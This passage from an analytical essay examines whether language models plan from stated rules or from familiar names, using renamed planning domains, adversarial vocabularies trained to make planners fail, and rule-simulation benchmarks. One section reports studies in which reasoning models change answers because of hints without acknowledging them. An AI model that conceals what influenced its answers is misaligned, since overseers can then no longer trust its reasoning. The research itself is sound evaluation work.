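GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 20 solved tasks to 0. The others lost between 6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 41% (DeepSeek-R1) of the tasks they had solved. Stronger planners mostly lost less, but not always in proportion. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 tasks with ordinary names, about as many as DeepSeek-R1, but its total fell to 142 after renaming, while DeepSeek-R1's fell to 93. As on PlanBench, a model's score with ordinary names does not reliably predict how much it depends on them.

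The losses also differ widely between domains, which the totals don't show. In Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions, even DeepSeek-R1 lost only 4 of its 38 successes. In Blocksworld it lost 16 of 19, and in Sokoban all ten. Testing it on only one domain could therefore greatly understate or overstate how much names affect its performance. Floortile is the only domain in which each of the four models lost at least five tasks.

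Some scores rose when random strings replaced the ordinary names. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more tasks in Blocksworld, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more in Transport. Chance is the more likely reason, since each task had one attempt and a model can give different answers to the same prompt, although ordinary names could in principle mislead a model. Differences of three or four tasks in a single domain are therefore weak evidence that the names affected the score.

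Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall drop of 14 tasks might be due to chance, depending on how many tasks changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse. The scores by domain imply at least 22 changes, 18 for the worse and 4 for the better. If there were no others, chance would be an unlikely explanation, just as it would be for 18 heads in 22 coin tosses. But gains and losses within a domain cancel out in its score, so more tasks may have changed. If more than about fifty did, a net loss of 14 would be within the usual range of chance. The losses of 53 for GPT-5 and 64 for DeepSeek-R1 are too large to explain this way, however many tasks changed.

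Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote considerably more reasoning for the renamed tasks, partly because the random names themselves take up more tokens. If each name takes ten tokens, writing out a 1,000-step Blocksworld plan once takes about 25,000 tokens, because each action mentions two or three names. That is more than a third of Gemini's limit of 65,536 tokens, and a model that drafts and checks its plan may write it more than once. A model can therefore fail because it reaches the token limit.

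In Blocksworld, Gemini's traces often follow the strategy of putting every block on the table first, so its high score reflects careful execution over hundreds of steps more than search. Floortile and Sokoban test search better because a careless move can make the goal unreachable. A painted tile can block a robot's way, and a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. When the names were replaced, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 14 of its 15 successes in Sokoban but only 18 of 25 in Floortile.

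Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest model with known scores on renamed planning tasks. As of early December 2026, no such scores were known for the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 families. These models are stronger, so the scores above are out of date as a measure of what AI can now do, but they remain the best available evidence on how names affect planning.

### Renaming a quarter of the names at a time

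If a model relies on familiar names, replacing some of them should lower its score less than replacing all of them. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* tests this with Qwen 2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model. The model attempts the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the predicate and action names replaced by placeholders such as "pred7".

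| Names replaced | Tasks solved, of 40 | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| All | 16 | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

The model never refused or declared a task unsolvable. It failed more often because it wrote more malformed and illegal actions. The paper attributes the whole drop to how interpretable the names are. Since the tasks don't change, the names must be responsible for any real drop, but interpretability may not be the only reason. "Act1" and "act3" are meaningless, but they are also easy to mix up. Testing the model with short, distinct nonsense words would show how much each of these contributes.

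With 40 tasks, each interval is nearly 30 points wide. The first and last intervals barely overlap, which makes an overall decline likely. The differences between neighbouring levels are too small to interpret, so it is unclear whether performance falls steadily or drops mostly after half the names are replaced. The intervals also treat each level as a separate sample, but the same tasks are used at each level. Counting how many of the 27 tasks solved with the original names were still solved after renaming, and how many others were newly solved, would give a more sensitive test.

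Another experiment in the paper compared 40 Blocksworld tasks with 40 separately generated Mystery Blocksworld tasks, rather than renaming the same tasks. Qwen 2.5-72B scored 30% with the ordinary names and 35% with the placeholders. The placeholder set may have happened to contain easier tasks, or 12 and 14 successes out of 40 may be too close to tell apart. Either explanation is more plausible than that renaming helped.

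Qwen 2.5-72B still solved 40% of its tasks with every name replaced, while the much larger LLaMA 3.1 405B solved under 1% in PlanBench's Mystery Blocksworld. Qwen's test may have been easier because its 40 tasks came from a pool in which half have plans of four steps or fewer, the placeholders were neutral, and the renamed file kept its "blocks" label. Qwen was also limited to 2,048 output tokens, whereas reasoning models often write tens of thousands. The experiment shows that partial renaming can reduce one older, non-reasoning model's success rate without eliminating it. It would be worth repeating with a reasoning model and several hundred tasks.

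### Names chosen to make a model fail

Researchers usually pick new names by hand or at random, so they may miss the ones that cause the most failures. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, searched for such names automatically. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to propose new vocabularies for a planning domain. The small model received a reward when DeepSeek-V3.2, a reasoning model, produced a failed plan for a task written in the new vocabulary, and a further reward for names far in meaning from the originals. A solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution.

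The researchers then tested the trained model's vocabularies on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. For comparison, they also tested random English words and names that the small model had proposed before its training, when it had only been told to be deceptive. They used Blocksworld and two easy grid tasks: going to a named object, and picking up a key to unlock a door.

| Task and model | Original names | Random words | Deceptive names | Names from the trained model |
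|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |
| Unlock a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| Unlock a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 70% | 16% |
| Go to an object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 57% | 29% |
| Go to an object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 77% | 60% |

The effect of renaming evidently depends on the model, the task and the kind of names used. In Blocksworld, random words lowered o4-mini's score much more than deceptive ones did, while DeepSeek-R1 did equally badly with both. When DeepSeek-R1 had to go to an object, random words made almost no difference, but deceptive names reduced its successes by two fifths. The trained vocabularies led to the lowest scores in every row, although neither tested model had been used in the training. Each figure for renamed tasks comes from 50 vocabularies with five tasks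 each. If one vocabulary is especially confusing, all five of its tasks are likely to fail, so the figures are less precise than they would be with 250 independent tasks.

These low scores show how badly a model can do when the names are selected for causing failure, while the earlier scores with random names estimate how it does with a typical unfamiliar vocabulary. Unlike a classical planner, DeepSeek-R1 can clearly fail because of renaming, even on tasks as simple as fetching a key. A good average score with random strings would not have shown this.

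Obadinma and Zhu looked at the length of the prompts and how improbable their text was, and concluded that long names are not the main cause. DeepSeek-R1 also seems able to work out what the names mean. When the researchers asked it to translate each vocabulary for the go-to-an-object task into plain terms, it recovered most of the meanings, even in vocabularies that had made it plan badly. It then solved most of the tasks when given them in its own translation. GPT-4 gained little from its glossary, but DeepSeek-R1 could have gained a great deal from one it was able to write itself. Apparently it doesn't translate the names reliably, or keep to its translation, while planning.

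### Plan length and token limits

The same sensitivity to names can lower scores a little or a lot, depending on how long the plans are. The table below extends the earlier example, in which new names raise a model's rate of slips from one in a thousand steps to one in two hundred.

| Steps in the plan | Success with ordinary names | Success with new names | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
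| 10 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 60.6% | 29.9 |
| 300 | 74.1% | 22.2% | 51.9 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.7% | 36.1 |

The drop grows with plan length and then shrinks, because a model that fails most of the longest tasks anyway has few correct solutions that renaming could turn into failures. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, under either set of names, so its drop of zero doesn't show whether renaming affects it. The drop also shrinks when tasks are so easy that a model solves them all with either set of names. Comparing drops between models or experiments therefore requires tasks of the same size, and preferably a matching range of sizes, so that at least some tasks are neither too easy nor too hard to reveal a drop.

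This also makes Gemini 3.1 Pro's small drop more impressive than the same drop would be on PlanBench. Some of its valid plans have more than 200 steps. If the random strings had caused even one error per 200 steps on average, most of these plans would have been invalid.

If the renamed version takes twice as much reasoning, a token limit applied to both versions may cut off only the renamed attempts. The score then combines the effect of the names with the effect of having too few tokens. This may have happened to o1-preview, which seemed to have a limit. It took an average of 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld task, 83 seconds when the names were replaced with misleading words, and 111 seconds when they were replaced with random strings. A researcher can check for this problem by raising the limit until more tokens no longer improve the score, or by reporting the score at several limits.

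Without a tight token limit, the score may hardly change because the model makes up for the unfamiliar names by reasoning for longer. In Blocksworld, Obadinma and Zhu found that DeepSeek-R1's average output rose from about 14,000 tokens with the original names to about 31,000 with the trained vocabularies. In the task of going to an object, it fell from about 14,000 to 11,000, so unfamiliar names don't always lead to longer reasoning. Scores and token counts together show more about how much the names matter than scores alone.

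The models also differ in how much they cost to run. Valmeekam and colleagues report that in 2024, a hundred Blocksworld tasks cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. The group's 2025 paper includes a case study in which other ways of using more computation matched o1's results at the same price. Some of the improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview may therefore come from more computation per task rather than a better grasp of the rules.

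When the tasks and budget are held fixed, a drop in score too large for chance shows that the names mattered. The tasks that a model still solves are also evidence, because associations with words such as "truck" and "stack" can't explain plans made after those words were removed. DeepSeek-R1 lost two fifths of its successes in the eight domains, but it still produced 93 valid plans from files full of random strings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 231. The structure of each domain remained, however, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight domains from structure alone.

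## Whether the model recognises the disguised domain

A model that recognises Blocksworld when its terms are replaced with random strings doesn't have to work out how to solve it. Even if the task is new, the model can use the known method of first putting every block on the table, and write the plan in the unfamiliar vocabulary. Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 231 successes with random strings might therefore depend more on texts about famous puzzles than on the rules in the prompt.

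### The domains that Gemini recognised

Gemini 3.1 Pro returns reasoning text with its answers, and Corrêa and colleagues checked this text for signs that the model had identified the domains behind the random strings. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. In Sokoban, for example, it recognised the pattern of pushing boxes around a grid.

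The prompt may have made Transport easier to recognise. One of its two solved examples came from Logistics, which is also about delivering packages, and used that domain's ordinary names. The prompt's instructions also include the domain's name, which the researchers may not have replaced, since the paper lists only actions, predicates and objects as renamed. An unchanged domain name is an unlikely explanation, though, because it would have identified all eight domains.

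When random strings replaced the ordinary names, the number of tasks Gemini solved fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't (Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner). If Gemini could plan only by recalling methods for domains it recognised, it should have failed almost all of the 180 tasks in the second group. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that its ability "is not reducible to domain recall". The results support this conclusion well, provided that Gemini really didn't recognise those four domains.

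They are much weaker evidence about how far recognition helped in the other four. With only four domains in each group, a single domain can change the conclusion. The drop from 104 to 97 solved tasks is a net figure that includes a loss of seven in Floortile and a gain of four in Transport. Without Floortile, the total for the recognised domains is 79 under either set of names. Without Transport, it falls from 74 to 63, a loss of 15%.

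The domains also differ in difficulty. With ordinary names, Gemini solved 89 of the 90 tasks in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions. A model can probably work out a method for such domains from the rules, so it has little need to remember one. In Rovers, which is harder, Gemini solved 16 of 45 tasks with ordinary names and 15 with random strings.

The other models' scores suggest that the equal losses may hide a benefit. The table shows the total number of tasks each model solved in the same two sets of domains, first with ordinary names and then with random strings.

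| Model | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 (−76%) | 107 → 81 (−24%) |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 (−41%) | 132 → 109 (−17%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 (−13%) | 128 → 112 (−13%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 (−7%) | 141 → 134 (−5%) |

Random strings lowered the performance of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 far more in the domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognises than in the others. Planning with meaningless names may be hardest in those domains. If so, Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance should also have dropped more there than elsewhere. It didn't, perhaps because the model recognised the domains, or perhaps because it copes better with random strings. The trace analysis covered only Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 recognised any domains.

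An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping the domain fixed and varying whether the model is told what it is. For example, half the prompts for Rovers could include a sentence identifying the domain. If the model scored higher on those prompts, that would show that recognising Rovers helps the model, and the size of the difference would show how much.

### What a model gains by recognising Blocksworld

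QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides the clearest case of recognition making a task easier. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* gave it the same 300 four-block tasks with many different sets of names. When the names were random strings, QwQ explicitly identified the domain as Blocksworld and matched each string to an ordinary action. It then used about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, whereas its successful solutions under other new names typically took 15,000 to 20,000. With the ordinary Blocksworld names, its traces averaged about 3,600 tokens.

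*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* takes this as a sign that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in QwQ's training data. That is plausible, since the benchmark is public, but the domain may also have been easier to recognise under random strings than under real words. "Plant" and "harvest" suggest a garden, and QwQ did worst with vocabularies like this one, which formed a coherent story of their own or suggested reversible operations. Random strings suggest no story, so QwQ had only the structure to go on. Testing it on freshly generated strings would help to decide between the two explanations, because if QwQ had memorised the old strings, it should recognise the domain less often under new ones.

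Knowing the domain's identity helped GPT-4 much less. It solved only 10% of the Mystery Blocksworld tasks even with the glossary from Valmeekam and colleagues. GPT-4 did not have to recognise the domain itself, because the prompt suggested thinking of the objects as blocks that one hand stacks in towers on a table, and explained every fact and action in those terms. The prompt also pointed out that the rules prevent picking up the bottom block of a tower, and twice reminded the model to translate the plan back.

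A model that recognises the domain still has to translate the facts, apply the method it recalls and translate each action back without mixing up the names. A reasoning model can write out the translation and refer to it as it goes, which may be why recognition saved QwQ so much work.

### Recognition as a sign of understanding

To recognise a domain from structure alone, a model has to use the rules. In one of the random-string tasks that Valmeekam and colleagues print, the fact "cql4o62p1yeke3ok" applies to no particular object. Two of the four actions require it and make it false, and the other two make it true again. This pattern fits something that can do one job at a time, such as a hand. Anyone who combines this clue with the task's only relation between two objects is close to identifying Blocksworld. Getting that far means working out what the actions require and change, which is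 a large part of knowing the rules.

But a model could also recognise Blocksworld from a rougher outline. Four actions and five predicates, one of which takes no object, may be enough, even if the model hasn't checked every precondition. It could then fill in the remaining rules from memory. Nobody would notice on standard Blocksworld, because the remembered rules are correct.

Once it recognises the domain, the model may not search for a plan at all. Gemini tends to put every block on the table first, even when it could have kept part of an existing tower. This is consistent with following a textbook method, although a model could also work out such a simple method for itself. A valid plan in a recognised domain is therefore decent evidence that the model extracted some structure from the rules, but weak evidence that it can plan in a domain where it knows no method. Changing a rule would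 help distinguish these two abilities.

*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write Python programs that solve any task from a given domain. The models sometimes did better when meaningless symbols replaced the names, so that "(at dog kitchen)" became "(p2 o1 o3)". The paper describes this as a challenge to the view that models reason from word meanings and memorise solutions. The result is evidence against dependence on the words, but a model that identified the domain from its structure could still have written a program it remembered.

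### When a trace doesn't mention the domain

The claim that Gemini failed to recognise four domains is based on what its reasoning text did not mention. A model might use a familiar method without naming the domain it comes from. It might also recognise a lift in Miconic without connecting it to a planning competition.

Moreover, the text may not have been Gemini's full trace. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) say in *Position* that no major developer, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, shows users its models' actual intermediate tokens, but Corrêa and colleagues describe Gemini as exposing its reasoning tokens. If Corrêa and colleagues were reading summaries, these could have omitted a passing remark about a domain. QwQ's weights are public, so researchers can read everything it writes, and the absence of any mention of Blocksworld in its traces under the domain's other vocabularies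 is therefore better evidence.

Full traces also omit things that influence the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve open-weight reasoning models, including QwQ-32B, 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, the share of cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier tests using the same method found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

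In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of an influence in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so final answers can omit an influence that the reasoning mentions. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Recognising a disguised domain is also helpful, so a model might not mention it either.

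These rates depend partly on how researchers measure them. Three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Hints in multiple-choice questions also differ from planning methods, because a model can adopt a suggested answer in one step, while a method for a 200-step plan is likely to leave signs throughout the reasoning.

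The Gemini result is hard to explain as occasional failure to mention a domain it had recognised. Suppose Gemini had recognised Spanner every time and mentioned it in 40% of its traces, about the lowest rate in Young's experiment. If the mentions were independent, the chance of finding none in ten traces would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Gemini would have had to omit the domain systematically, even though it regularly identified Sokoban and three others. It therefore probably didn't explicitly identify Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. It is harder to rule out that it noticed a partial resemblance to something familiar.

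### Whether traces show reasoning at all

Kambhampati and colleagues object more fundamentally that researchers shouldn't treat this text as a record of reasoning, and they prefer to call it "intermediate tokens". Developers usually reward a model for correct final answers without checking whether the text before the answer is sound. Words such as "aha" or "wait" may imitate human working without serving the same function. Their example is DeepSeek-R1's output for a Mystery Blocksworld task, which contains pages of "Hmm" and "Wait" before a plan of four actions.

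A model's explanation can be wrong even when its actions are right. Valmeekam and colleagues print a random-string task in which one object starts on top of another and the goal is to swap them. OpenAI's o1-preview correctly begins by taking the upper object off, but its answer describes this action as reversing the relationship between the objects. The action only removes the relationship, and the reversal comes with the last action. This explanation was written for the user, as OpenAI hides o1-preview's actual trace.

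In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 30-by-30-cell mazes to test whether the content of a trace matters. The training examples included traces from A\*, a search algorithm that always continues from the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Each trace listed the cells the algorithm considered, so a program could check whether a model's own trace was a valid run of A\*.

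The researchers then paired each training maze with the trace of a different maze while keeping the correct solution. The swapped traces had the right format but were unrelated to the maze. The table shows how often the models found a valid path in new mazes like those in training and in cave-like mazes generated by a random walk.

| Mazes in training | Traces in training | Mazes like those in training | Caves |
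|---|---|---|---|
| Branching paths without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Branching paths without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Branching paths without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Traces helped greatly, even when they described the wrong maze. When the training data mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy fell and then rose again as the swapped share grew, which suggests that a consistent pattern mattered more than correct content. Reinforcement learning further weakened the link between valid traces and correct answers. For the model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls and correct traces, it raised accuracy on mazes of that kind from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

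So a correct answer doesn't show that the text before it is a sound derivation. The traces of QwQ or Gemini may still be more informative than those of the maze models, which had about 380 million parameters and no general knowledge of language. The researchers had also deliberately trained some of the maze models to write irrelevant text. Fine-tuning a larger pretrained model, Qwen3 8B, gave largely consistent results, but it too was trained on traces supplied from outside. And when the maze model trained on correct traces solved a maze of the familiar loop-free kind, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time.

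Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages in a trace may mean what a human reader takes them to mean, but they think this could be accidental and is no basis for trusting an answer. Whether to trust an answer is a separate question from whether the model recognised Blocksworld. VAL can check the plan whatever the trace contains, so the trace only has to provide some evidence of recognition, which other measurements can support.

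QwQ's token counts are one such measurement. Trace length is generally a poor guide to difficulty. In the maze experiments, its rank correlation with the amount of search A\* needed was 0.98 in familiar mazes but 0.02 in unfamiliar ones. But renaming preserves the rules, so QwQ's tasks were equally difficult under every vocabulary. The drop from at least 15,000 tokens to 2,000 is consistent with QwQ having recognised something familiar. This evidence doesn't rely on taking the words in the trace at face value.

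A more direct test would be to delete the sentence in QwQ's trace that identifies Blocksworld, or replace it with a false identification, and let the model continue. If the rest of the reasoning became longer or its plans failed more often, the identification must have contributed to the solution.

### Randomly generated domains

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by inventing domains that no model has read about, so that there is no disguised Blocksworld to recognise or published method to recall. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) describes a program that randomly generates planning domains, including the objects, the kinds of fact, the actions with their preconditions and effects, the initial state and the goal. The names are neutral, such as "action_0" and "fluent_0".

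However, random rules don't always make a task demanding. The example that Lacombe and colleagues print has one action without preconditions, which makes a fact true of whichever object it is applied to. The goal is to make that fact true of two objects, so the solution is to apply the action to each of them. A model can solve this without a remembered method, but with hardly any planning. The generator therefore has a difficulty setting, which controls features such as the length of the plan.

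In a second paper under the same title, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) contrast their generator, which is meant to cover every kind of STRIPS task, with collections that include Sokoban or the Tower of Hanoi as fixed domains. They tested GPT-5 on 200 examples of each task in their collection at an easy and a hard setting, and report that all the tasks, including planning, were challenging for it. The planning score is not a simple success rate, because a valid plan loses points if it is longer than necessary.

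Newer models still have trouble with parts of the collection. In the latest *Reasoning Core* paper, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 50 kinds of task, including planning in random domains. With its high reasoning setting, the model averaged below 0.75 out of 1 on 18 of them. Some of these low scores may come from the output limit of 8,192 tokens, about half of what QwQ typically needed to solve Mystery Blocksworld with four blocks.

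Generated tasks can also be wrong. When Sileo and colleagues audited two other collections of generated puzzles, they found serious defects in 13 of the 105 generators in one collection and in nine generators in the other. One generator placed the inequality signs in a number puzzle at random, so its stored solution satisfied all the signs only about one time in sixteen. They also corrected errors in their own tasks during development. In a random planning domain, a mismatch between the prompt and the checker would look like a failure by the model, and the unfamiliar rules would make the mismatch harder for a person to spot.

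Even an error-free random domain doesn't separate knowledge of the rules from planning ability. For example, *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters did well in the domains it had trained on but produced no valid plan for any of 500 tasks in two established domains that were new to it, Rover and Briefcase. The model rarely broke a precondition, but it went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal, which looks more like a failure to plan than ignorance of the rules.

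None of these experiments compares random domains with familiar ones of equal difficulty, so they can't show how much a model gains from recognition. For a fair comparison, researchers could use a classical planner to match the tasks by plan length and amount of search required, then replace all the names with random strings. If a model did equally well on both sets, recognition would contribute little to its score.

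## Tests of the rules that ask for no plan

A model that fails to reach the goal in an unfamiliar domain may still know the domain's rules. The direct way to test this is to ask the model what a given action would change, or which actions are currently allowed. Answering these questions requires no search, and remembering a method for solving the puzzle doesn't help.

### Simulating 35 games

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the complete rules of 35 games, including chess, checkers and versions of Pac-Man and Rubik's cube. The rules were written in GDL (Game Description Language), a logical notation that, like PDDL, defines which moves are legal and what each one changes. In PDDL a fact stays true until an action deletes it, but in GDL every fact lapses after each move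 unless a rule carries it over.

The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A simulator computed the correct answers. The table shows how often each model's answer matched the simulator's exactly, with no fact or move missing or added.

| Task | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the state after one move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
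| List all legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Give the state after five moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the resulting state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

Of the four models, only Llama is not a reasoning model. The prompt asked for the answer alone, so Llama could not write out its steps, while the others could presumably still reason before answering.

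Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95.6% is good evidence that it can work out what an action does from written rules. It got at least 85% of next states right in 34 of the 35 games. Listing the legal moves was harder. In chess, Gemini got 85% of next states right but only 15% of the lists. However, a chess position often has thirty or more legal moves, and a model that judged each of thirty moves with 98% accuracy would get the whole list right only 55% of the time. Passing this test therefore requires applying the preconditions very reliably, and a list that is wrong by one or two moves is weak evidence that the model doesn't know them.

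Other errors came from failing to combine rules. In a game called battlebrushes, the rule for moving refers to "adjacent" squares, and a separate rule defines these as squares in the four main directions. The models sometimes proposed diagonal moves. Across the 35 games, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do worse in games whose rules depended on other rules several levels deep.

### Accuracy over several moves

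If Gemini had an independent 95.6% chance of getting each move right, *p*ᴸ would predict 0.956⁵, or 80%, for five moves. The actual figure was 73.4%. This comparison is rough for several reasons:

- The 95.6% is an average over games of very different difficulty. Applying the formula to each game separately and then averaging raises the prediction to 83%.
- The one-move test supplied the current state, but in the five-move test the model had to work out the initial state from the rules.
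- Only the final state counted, so an early slip could disappear if a later move overwrote the wrong fact.
- Some failures were errors of notation. In battlebrushes, Gemini's score fell from 95% for one move to 30% for five, and Świechowski and colleagues report that it repeatedly put brackets in the wrong places although it had identified the relevant facts.

Gemini scored 95.6% when it was given the state, but 86.3% when it had to start from the initial state and apply a single move. Two small versions of checkers account for more than half of this gap, since Gemini's score in both was 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. In these games, the initial state includes facts about the white squares. No rule carries these facts over, so they should vanish after the first move, but models often kept them.

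After the first move, Gemini's accuracy fell slowly, by about 2% per additional move, to 73.4% at five moves and 70.3% at ten. The accuracy at ten moves was above the 64% that *p*ᴸ predicts. This pattern fits a misreading that spoils some games at every length, combined with a low rate of slips.

### New names in a task without planning

The researchers also repeated the five-move test with three kinds of replacement names. For example, "cell" became the random string "AoinIj6", the placeholder "term12" or the dictionary word "openvessel".

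| Names | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

GPT-OSS 120B lost four fifths of its successes when random strings replaced the original names, although the prompt contained both the rules and the moves. A drop in planning scores after renaming therefore doesn't necessarily come from worse planning. The new names may make it harder to apply the rules and keep track of the state.

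Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop with random strings could be due to chance (p = 0.11), but its drops with placeholders and dictionary words are too large for that. It also scored lower with dictionary words than with random strings, probably because the words' ordinary meanings interfere. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that placeholders such as "term12" and "term13" are easy to confuse, but Gemini's scores with placeholders and random strings are too close to confirm this.

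o1-preview scored low on Blocksworld with random strings, but that test changed the format as well as the names. When the format stayed the same, random strings were the easier kind of renaming for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though they had only five to eight characters instead of sixteen. So the change to PDDL, or the loss of a possibly familiar vocabulary, may explain o1-preview's low score better than the strings themselves.

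The accuracy gap between original names and placeholders grew with the number of moves. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 8.9 percentage points at one move and 18.1 at ten. Its accuracy with placeholders fell from about 77% to 52%, a relative drop of roughly 4% per additional move, about twice the rate with the original names. This would be expected if unfamiliar names made slips more frequent. The gap at one move shows that they also caused errors from the start.

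### Missing rules that the models filled in

A trading game called farmers accidentally tested whether models follow unexpected rules. Its description omits two rules, probably by mistake, so a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kinds already held. The game is still playable without the two rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash answered as though the rules were there and the player kept the other goods.

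When Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it identified the missing rules. It could evidently detect the gap, but it had earlier simulated the game that the description's author probably intended. The simulation prompt forbade comments, so Gemini had no opportunity to report the gap then.

High scores on a familiar domain's standard rules can hide the same habit, because the rules that a model fills in are then correct.

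### Questions about thirteen planning domains

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) contains yes/no and multiple-choice questions about thirteen planning domains, including Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers. Its seven types of question range from whether an action is allowed to whether a whole plan works. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adds an eighth type and makes the questions open-ended, so that a model has to, for example, list every allowed action instead of judging one. Programs check the answers, running a classical planner where necessary.

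The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 50% on the yes/no questions and 25% on the multiple-choice ones.

| Subject of the question | o1-preview, yes/no | o1-preview, multiple choice | o1-preview, open | GPT-OSS 120B, open | DeepSeek-R1, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions are allowed now | 93 | 95 | 44 | 0 | 5 |
| What an action changes | 98 | 96 | 89 | 79 | 77 |
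| Which facts can never become true | 87 | 86 | 66 | 68 | 24 |
| Which actions can never become possible | 73 | 85 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Whether a plan works, or where it fails | 90 | 63 | 26 | 70 | 53 |
| Which steps of a plan are unnecessary | 88 | 89 | 46 | 5 | 52 |
| Which facts every plan must make true | 98 | 96 | 56 | 49 | 20 |
| Which action brings the goal closer | – | – | 80 | 78 | 36 |

The models did best on questions about what an action changes. In the open-ended version, a model has to give only the facts that change. This matters because most of a state usually stays the same, and copying those parts can hide a model's errors about the rest. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on simulating environments. With reasoning enabled, the models gave the correct state in 99–100% of cases where nothing had changed, but in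 only 19–25% of cases where something had.

Some of the low open-ended scores are weak evidence about whether a model knows the rules. GPT-OSS 120B never gave a complete and correct list of allowed actions, yet it got 71% of the legal-move lists right in the 35 games. A likely cause of the low scores is the length limit, which was 4,000 tokens for the GPT-OSS models and 1,000 for the others. o1-preview had used an average of about 5,700 tokens on the earlier multiple-choice questions.

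o1-preview's score of 26% for finding where a plan fails is also misleading. The model has to give the number of the first illegal step, and 86% of its wrong answers were off by one. Counting those as correct would raise its score to about 90%, the same as on the yes/no questions. It seems to have had more trouble numbering the steps than recognizing that one was illegal.

The questions about actions that can never become possible are harder to dismiss. An action can be impossible because its preconditions can each become true, but never at the same time. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers, nine were "None", meaning every action can become possible, and four were that a block can't be stacked on itself. The model almost never identified a less obvious impossibility.

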